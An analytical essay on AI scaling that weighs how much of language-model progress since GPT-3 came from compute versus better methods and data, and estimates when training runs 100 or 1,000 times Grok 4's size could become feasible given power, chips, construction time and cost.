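Two predictions from 2020 concern a scale-up of about this size. Soon after GPT-3 came out, the writer Gwern Branwen published *The Scaling Hypothesis*, whose central claim was that larger neural networks trained on more varied data would keep developing more sophisticated abilities without anyone designing them in. Branwen calculated that up to a thousandfold increase in compute would lower GPT-3's loss by about 30%, but admitted not knowing what abilities this would bring.

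In the essay, Branwen wondered whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, and whether people would soon talk casually about a model 100 times its size, trained on 100 times as much data, including images and video. This model would be the core of an agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, such as coding.

Much of this has happened. There is an arms race, the largest published datasets are more than 100 times the size of GPT-3's, and reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks is now a standard part of training. Disclosed model sizes have grown by much less than a hundredfold. The essay was right about the direction of progress, but Branwen raised the agent as an open question and didn't predict when it would arrive or how well it would score.

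Lukas Finnveden made a more testable prediction in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), which took the benchmark scores of the different sizes of GPT-3 and extended the trends to larger models. Getting close to the best possible performance seemed to require at least a thousandfold increase in compute, at a cost of around a billion dollars. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, and thought that with unchanged methods it would more likely than not take a 100,000-fold to million-fold increase, or perhaps a tenth of that after allowing for better software and for bottlenecks such as data.

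GPT-4 provides an early check, because Epoch AI estimates that it took 67 times GPT-3's compute. These are some of the tests that both models took:

| Test | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79% | 95% | 96% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 52% | 96% | – |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| DROP (reading and calculating) | 37 | 81 | 96 |

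GPT-4, whose final training run cost about $40 million, was near the ceiling on the first two tests with less than a tenth of the minimum increase that Finnveden expected. It was still well short of people on the other two, as the extrapolation implied. Some of the early success may have come from test questions that were in the training data. Overall, though, scores on the tests of 2020 rose faster than the trend within GPT-3's family suggested. Finnveden extended a trend in size alone, while GPT-4 also benefited from better methods.

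### More recent forecasts

Models soon overtook two forecasts made in 2026. In January, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and if Astra's time horizon is a 40-hour working week, it reached the top of Cotra's range several months early.

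Models have also improved faster than expected at answering without written reasoning. One group of researchers, using data up to April 2026, forecast that their time horizon without it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks in the set.

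GPT-5 fell short of some expectations. According to ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, there were fairly good arguments in early 2025 that a large expansion of reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by that summer. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at the time to be a little over two hours. Progress that year was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but several training runs much larger than GPT-4's did not produce a very large jump in capability.

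Progress has been slowest on work that a program cannot grade. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organisation's standard for its employees.

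*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It uses the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five, which is always shorter than the 50% horizon. The horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

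METR does not present its chart as a measure of how much of a job AI can take over, and this gap is a strong objection to reading it that way. METR points out that its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas most work depends on context and on other people. It also says that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the horizon in OpenAI's data grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

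## How much of the improvement is due to scale

The best-known estimate is that slightly under two thirds of the progress in language models came from larger training runs and the rest from better methods. That estimate covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out post-training. Later estimates, applied to the growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4, put scale's share anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

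Developers could measure the contribution of scale directly by training two models, one with the compute of 2020 and the methods of 2025, and the other with the compute of 2025 and the methods of 2020. OpenAI has come close to training the first with its small open model gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Nobody has trained the second, which would mean spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model worse than its competitors. Researchers therefore have to infer the contribution of scale from models that developers built for other reasons.

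### Effective compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, separated the two causes statistically. They collected the losses of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text, along with each model's size, training data and date. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the real quantities with "effective" ones that grow as methods improve:

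effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

Here "years" is the time since a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. If b is 0.7, a developer needs half as many tokens as the year before to get the same benefit from data. The fit estimates both rates from how much better newer models predict text than older models of the same size trained on the same amount of data.

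Effective compute is the amount of compute that a developer using the reference year's methods would need to match a newer model. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so effective compute is proportional to effective parameters times effective tokens. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

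From 2014 to 2023, that rate implies a 22,000-fold gain from methods. Training compute grew about a millionfold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Because the two gains multiply, their shares of the total are proportional to their logarithms. A million is six factors of ten and 22,000 is a little over four, so scale accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute.

The same calculation works for the models of 2020 and 2025. Grok 4 came out 5.1 years after GPT-3 and took about 1,600 times the compute. At one doubling every eight months, methods improved about 200-fold in that time. Grok 4's effective compute is therefore

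1,600 × 200 = 320,000 times GPT-3's,

and scale again accounts for 58%.

Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of change contributed to the fall in loss from one model to another. The benefit of a better method depends on the size of the model that uses it, so they averaged over the different orders in which the changes could have been made. Between an early 2018 transformer and GPT-3, they attribute 57% of the improvement to more parameters, 36% to more data and 7% to better methods. Across their comparisons, scale accounts for 60–95% of the improvement.

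The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending a trend, and no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain anywhere near that large. Compute and methods improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in the fit. The estimated gain from better methods also includes the gain from better training text.

### Later estimates

Epoch AI has collected the main estimates of progress in pretraining, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. The newsletter's best guess, which also covers post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

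One cause of this spread is that researchers have few models to work with, because developers keep compute secret and benchmarks saturate. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. OpenAI was using its compute better than xAI. Methods did not improve fivefold in a month, a rate that would compound to 240-million-fold in a year.

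The statistical approach has the opposite weakness, since it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate.

Some of the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly other developers match a leading model. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* reports rates of 16-fold to 26-fold a year at three of its capability levels. These developers can train on the leader's outputs, so the rates are probably higher than the rate at which the leader's own methods improve.

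The lowest estimate comes from an experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with every combination. They used the same tokeniser throughout and compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

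The 2019 collection consisted of pages linked on Reddit. The 2025 one drew on the whole web, and its developers trained a filter to pick out the text that most improves a model. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain.

These results may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han's largest runs used about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute. They point out that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may do better with a bigger and less selective collection. They also think new model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which a small experiment can't measure.

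Another small-scale comparison gives a similar result. In early 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. A program called nanochat can now train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests one plausible breakdown: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from tuning the software to the hardware, and 8-fold from better data. These numbers are offered only as a sanity check, by someone with no experience of training language models.

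The next table applies the different rates to the 5.1 years from GPT-3 to Grok 4:

| Yearly gain from methods | Total gain from methods | Effective compute, relative to GPT-3 | Share due to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han) | 10 | 16,000 | 76% |
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 200 | 320,000 | 58% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 130,000 | 200 million | 39% |
| 50-fold (top of Epoch AI's range) | 460 million | 740 billion | 27% |

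The estimates differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Patel and Han tested only public recipes and public text, while Epoch AI's best guess includes reasoning training. But the last row is hard to believe, because it would mean a developer with 2025 methods could match GPT-3 with about two billionths of its compute.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern components from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Even with generous allowances for data and other improvements they did not test,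 they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far below 22,000-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose value grows with compute. One is the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the lowest performance level they compared, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The other change is the move from the 2020 advice on model size to the Chinchilla advice.

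At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, the results extrapolate to a 352-fold improvement from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. The total is about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters.

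The Chinchilla correction shows why the effects of scale and better methods are hard to separate. A developer following the 2020 advice with Grok 4's compute would have trained a dense model of about 41 trillion parameters on only 2 trillion tokens. A well-proportioned model would reach the same loss with about a fourteenth of the compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. At GPT-3's scale, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6. So the correction looks minor and scale gets most of the credit if methods improve before compute grows, but the correction looks very valuable if compute grows first.

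The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps using the same mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. The developer's methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a dense transformer, because the advantage over the dense transformer stays at about 2-fold.

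GPT-3 is a dense transformer, so that design is the better reference for the period since 2020, which excludes the 352-fold gain. The two largest remaining gains are 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2-fold from mixtures of experts, or about 7-fold together. Replacing the 2-fold figure with the sevenfold advantage that Ant Group measured for its own mixture of experts raises the total to about 26-fold. Both totals are well below the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies, so either the rate is too high for these years or much of the gain came from data and training techniques that the experiments did not cover.

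*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the disagreement in two formulas. In the usual one, capability is C = A × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. An extreme alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better methods help only as far as there is compute to use them. Suppose A is 1,000 and T is 10. Capability is then 100, and improving A to 10,000 changes nothing, while doubling T to 20 raises capability to 400.

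The paper accepts that past methods were biased towards large scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed such methods because compute was growing. If compute had stopped growing after 2020, they might have looked for improvements that work in small models. In that case, AI would have progressed more without larger training runs than these calculations imply.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

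OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to the low cost of post-training at the time. If a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, tripling the post-training costs another $4 million, while tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling the post-training was at least as useful.

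Epoch AI estimates that with reasoning training, in which a model practises working through long chains of steps, developers can reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the performance that originally took $202 million. The estimate is rough because it is based on little data and the saving varies by benchmark.

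OpenAI could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI thinks there was too little time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs problems and data that take time to prepare. OpenAI also had reason to hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

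Other evidence also suggests that post-training matters. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, which had far more pretraining, scores only 10 points above it. By this measure, reasoning training produced more than twice the improvement over GPT-4o that the larger pretraining run did. Benchmarks favour reasoning models somewhat, since many of them test the kinds of problems these models are trained on.

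Some of the gains from post-training also come from scale. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase reasoning compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Tripling post-training would then require a large increase in total compute. Developing GPT-5 probably also took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, because of the experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

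Llama 4 Behemoth did not clearly lead its rivals, although it used more training compute than most of them. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while Behemoth used more. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, tripling compute improves a model about as much as a year of progress in methods, so a developer with three times the compute but methods a year behind would only have matched its rivals.

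The two cases show that, among leading developers in 2025, differences in method could outweigh a severalfold difference in compute. They do not show that compute is unimportant. Meta had not finished training Behemoth when it published the results, and nobody knows how well the model would have done with OpenAI's data and post-training.

### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models also move some of the computation from training to use. A model with 100 billion active parameters does about 200 billion operations per token, so a direct answer of 200 tokens takes 4 × 10¹³ operations. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁵, or 50 times as many.

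A tenfold cut in GPT-4.5's training compute would save about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the middle of the hardware estimate. That is enough for the extra reasoning in about 120 billion answers, or four months of use at a billion answers a day. A smaller model would also do less arithmetic per token, so the saved compute would last longer.

A comparison of training compute leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions. If a model scores higher because it writes 50 times as much before answering, the gain will look like the result of better methods, even though the model uses far more compute on each question. So although the tenfold reduction in pretraining compute is real, it overstates how much less compute the whole system needs.

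### Small models that match large ones

Stanford HAI calls Olmo 3.1 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, comparable to Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times its size. One of the benchmarks Stanford HAI names is AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, on which its own chart shows Olmo scoring 78.1% and Grok 4 scoring 92.7%. Calling the two models comparable is generous, since Olmo made three times as many errors.

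The result is still impressive because Olmo took so little compute. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens. That is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the six-operation rule, about 3.4 times GPT-3's total and 1/470 of Grok 4's. Training Olmo 3 Think, the version just before 3.1, took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is within the range of cost estimates for GPT-3's final run.

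Olmo 3.1 Think scores 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3, and 96.2% on MATH, compared with about 5%. On these two tests, a model trained on a budget close to GPT-3's can now achieve most of the improvement of the past five years. It achieves less of the improvement on harder tests. Olmo scores 57.5% on GPQA, while GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of its questions.

Stanford HAI credits Olmo's results to pruning, deduplication and curation of the training data "alone", but the model also had extensive reasoning training. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, is the same size and has no such training:

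| Test | OLMo 2 Instruct, 32 billion | Olmo 3.1 Think, 32 billion | Qwen 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.9% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 49.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 77.1% | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.4% | 57.5% | 67.3% |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 37.2% | 30.9% | 30.7% |

Olmo improves on OLMo 2 most in mathematics, which reasoning training targets directly, but does worse on obscure facts. Alibaba's Qwen model was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo. It does better than Olmo on MMLU and GPQA but not in mathematics or on obscure facts, so the extra data helped with only some kinds of question.

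Small models in general have improved quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

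The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason, according to Roodman and Bye, is that companies can charge more for a new ability until competitors catch up. The average rate also differs by subject, at 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. Roodman's longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the start of the 13-fold trend to 2023.

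Lower prices are only partly due to better methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, used open models to control for competition and adjusted for the falling cost of hardware. It attributed the remaining gain, about threefold a year, to better methods, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If chips deliver about 1.5 times as much per dollar each year, methods and hardware together explain a 4.5-fold annual fall in price. The other factor of three would have to come from competition and lower profit margins, though the studies cover different models and dates.

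A falling price for a fixed score is also not evidence of how to reach a higher one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that answers have become cheaper mainly because of distillation, in which small models learn from the largest ones and improve as the largest ones improve. If so, the price falls because a company first paid for a large training run.

### The case that scale is still the main cause

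Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", with algorithms and data as other important factors. This view is consistent with GPT-5 and Olmo doing well with modest training runs, because the compute in a model's final run is only part of what went into it.

Researchers need large experiments to find good methods. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods help only larger models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2, so researchers could not have learned its value until larger models existed. OpenAI's research budget fits this argument, since in 2024 the company spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final training runs.

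Small models also benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own training totals. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Any model that learns from synthetic text benefits in the same way, though to a lesser degree. This includes Olmo, whose post-training data contains reasoning written by other models. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability but does not let a developer reach a higher level with the same compute. If every developer had stopped at GPT-3's scale, there would have been no larger models for small ones to learn from.

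OpenAI's choices since GPT-5 also support this view. In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, because easy gains from post-training would run out. GPT-6 Astra took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times as much as GPT-5 if GPT-5 took a fifth of Grok 4's compute. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining, and the losses the company published in November 2026 fell steeply over the same period.

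Anthropic's results are evidence against a large role for scale. Claude Fable 5.1 beat Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. If it is among the 2026 Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, it did so with at most about a ninth of Astra's training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute used for experiments and for generating synthetic data, so the case for scale is strongest when it is about a company's total compute rather than the size of its largest training run.

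## Whether another hundredfold or thousandfold increase can follow

A training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's should be physically possible in 2028, though developers may not do one until about 2031. A run 1,000 times the size would take the equivalent of about 37 million Nvidia H100s, even if it lasted 200 days and used 8-bit numbers. That is nearly twice the capacity of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

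### Two growth rates

At 5-fold growth a year, the rate for frontier models since 2020, a hundredfold increase takes log 100 / log 5 = 2.9 years. At 2.5-fold growth a year, it takes 5 years.

| Target | At 5-fold a year | At 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁸ FLOP) | 2.9 years, mid-2028 | 5.0 years, mid-2030 |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁹ FLOP) | 4.3 years, late 2029 | 7.5 years, early 2033 |

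These dates count from Grok 4's release in July 2025. On current estimates, the record has grown more slowly than either rate since then. If we count from GPT-6 Astra instead, the hundredfold dates move to early 2029 and early 2031, and the thousandfold dates to the summers of 2030 and 2033.

The lower rate comes from the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. It also sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

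The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, because each uses a small share of that supply. Grok 4's 100,000 to 200,000 chips were 1% or 2% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. A developer can buy a larger share of the chips, put more of its own chips into one run, or train for longer, but each of these has a limit.

In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry.

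Training time has less room to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Grok 4's chip-hours correspond to 51 to 103 days of training, so extending a run of that length to a full year would give a one-time four- to sevenfold increase in compute.

### What the largest site could do now

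The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the former xAI. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, 100 days of training on the whole site would come to

1.5 million × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

or ten times Grok 4. With 8-bit numbers, which double the chips' peak speed, it would be 10²⁸.

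The figure of 1.5 million may be a little high. Epoch AI's August 2026 page on the site, *Colossus 2*, gives 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's November ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, still gives 946 megawatts. With 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the same run would reach 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

No known training run has used that much compute. Colossus 2 only passed a million H100-equivalents in June 2026, so a model trained on all of it might not have been released yet. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor.

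Developers also need most of their chips for other work. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it kept to its earlier shares, using half its capacity for research and a tenth of that half for final training runs, about 87,000 would be available for final runs. At 40% utilisation, these would do 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could do a run several times as large without buying more chips, but it would have to take capacity from its customers or researchers.

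### The 2024 forecast

According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4. The researchers estimated separately how large a run each of several limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 20 to 600 |
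| Power across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Every range allows a hundredfold increase. A thousandfold increase exceeds the single-campus range and is more than twice the overall estimate. The data range is so wide because it depends on how far images, video and machine-written text can replace human text, which is running short.

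Latency limits the speed of training no matter how many chips are used. A model learns from its text in batches, and each batch has to wait for the adjustments from the one before. Each batch takes a minimum time because the chips have to exchange results at every layer of the network, so a run of a given length can fit only so many batches. Moving data between chips becomes a problem before latency does. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the start of that problem at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Larger batches might overcome both limits, but beyond a certain size they make training less efficient.

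The largest training runs have kept pace with the forecast so far. Epoch AI started from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and assumed 4-fold growth a year, which gives 8 × 10²⁶ two years later. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ is slightly higher. However, this comparison makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because Gemini Ultra had already reached the starting level in December 2023. The largest run would now have to grow about 3.5-fold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach only about 5 × 10²⁸, the hundredfold mark.

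### Power

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100s, which need up to 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or about 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 run would use about 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, 8-bit numbers to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

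By the same arithmetic, a run 100 times the size of Grok 4's would need about 1.5 gigawatts, and one 1,000 times the size would need 15. The largest working site in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, had about 1.04 gigawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, the most of any site in the ranking. That campus could power the hundredfold run, but the thousandfold run would need many sites. Developers have some experience with this, since Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster.

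The total power supply for AI is growing faster than the 2024 study assumed. In 2024, Epoch AI expected American data centres to have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030. In November 2025, its *What you need to know about AI data centers* projected a need for 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American power generation and about 90% of Britain's.

Even so, a single 15-gigawatt run would require the United States to have about 58 gigawatts of power for AI in total. This assumes, as the 2024 study did, that the best-equipped company could put about 26% of the country's AI power into one run.

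The grid expands more slowly than the data centres. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, and in 2024 new power plants were waiting an average of five years for a connection. Companies avoid these delays by generating power on site, usually from natural gas, because they can build gas plants in under two years. SpaceXAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

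### Chips

In 2024, the main obstacles to making more AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI expected manufacturers to make 30–100% more chips each year, and new chips to get 44% faster each year. Together, these would increase computing power 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and the actual rate of 2.5-fold is within that range.

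A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get at most about a fifth of production, so manufacturers would have to make about 100 million. They had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. The installed total tripled that year, so they sold roughly 13 million of those in 2025 alone. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 100 million in 2027.

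Chip production alone is therefore unlikely to prevent a run of that size by 2030. But developers also need chips to serve their customers, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that users' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

### Construction time

Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, though some have gone up faster. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had the equivalent of 278,000 H100 chips running there that October. It reached the equivalent of 1.1 million 16 months after clearing began. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

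Epoch AI expected in June 2026 that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Several much larger ones should then open within a few months:

| Site | Projected date | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

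If Meta used all of Hyperion for one training run, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, it could reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 200 days. That would complete the hundredfold increase in the summer of 2028, close to the date that 5-fold growth gives. Meta would have to finish the site on time and use it for nothing else for over half a year, so this is the earliest date rather than a forecast.

Longer building times could slow later increases. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year. A very large data centre with its own power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what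 one stage earns before they pay for the next, so each delay postpones all later stages. By this argument, the first trillion-dollar cluster would come around 2035 instead of 2030.

The argument is plausible, but one of its examples already looks too pessimistic. The article gave late 2029 or 2030 as the date for Hyperion, around two years later than the current projection. It also put yearly growth in OpenAI's compute spending at 2.2-fold, but Epoch AI now reports that OpenAI has committed to roughly tripling that spending in 2026, to about $50 billion.

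### Money

Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion for 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. At that price, a site on the scale of Hyperion would cost $120 billion, and the 37 million H100-equivalents needed for a run a thousand times larger would cost $1.2 trillion. If performance per dollar improves as fast for whole sites as for chips, at 49% a year, these costs will fall to about $30 billion and $300 billion by mid-2030.

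The runs themselves would cost less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run cost $490 million. Assuming the same improvement in price, a run 100 times larger would cost about $16 billion in mid-2028. A run 1,000 times larger would cost about $89 billion in late 2029, or $24 billion if the developer waited until 2033.

Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Because each dollar also buys 49% more performance each year, they can buy 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before. The growth in chip sales therefore depends on spending continuing to rise by about 70% a year.

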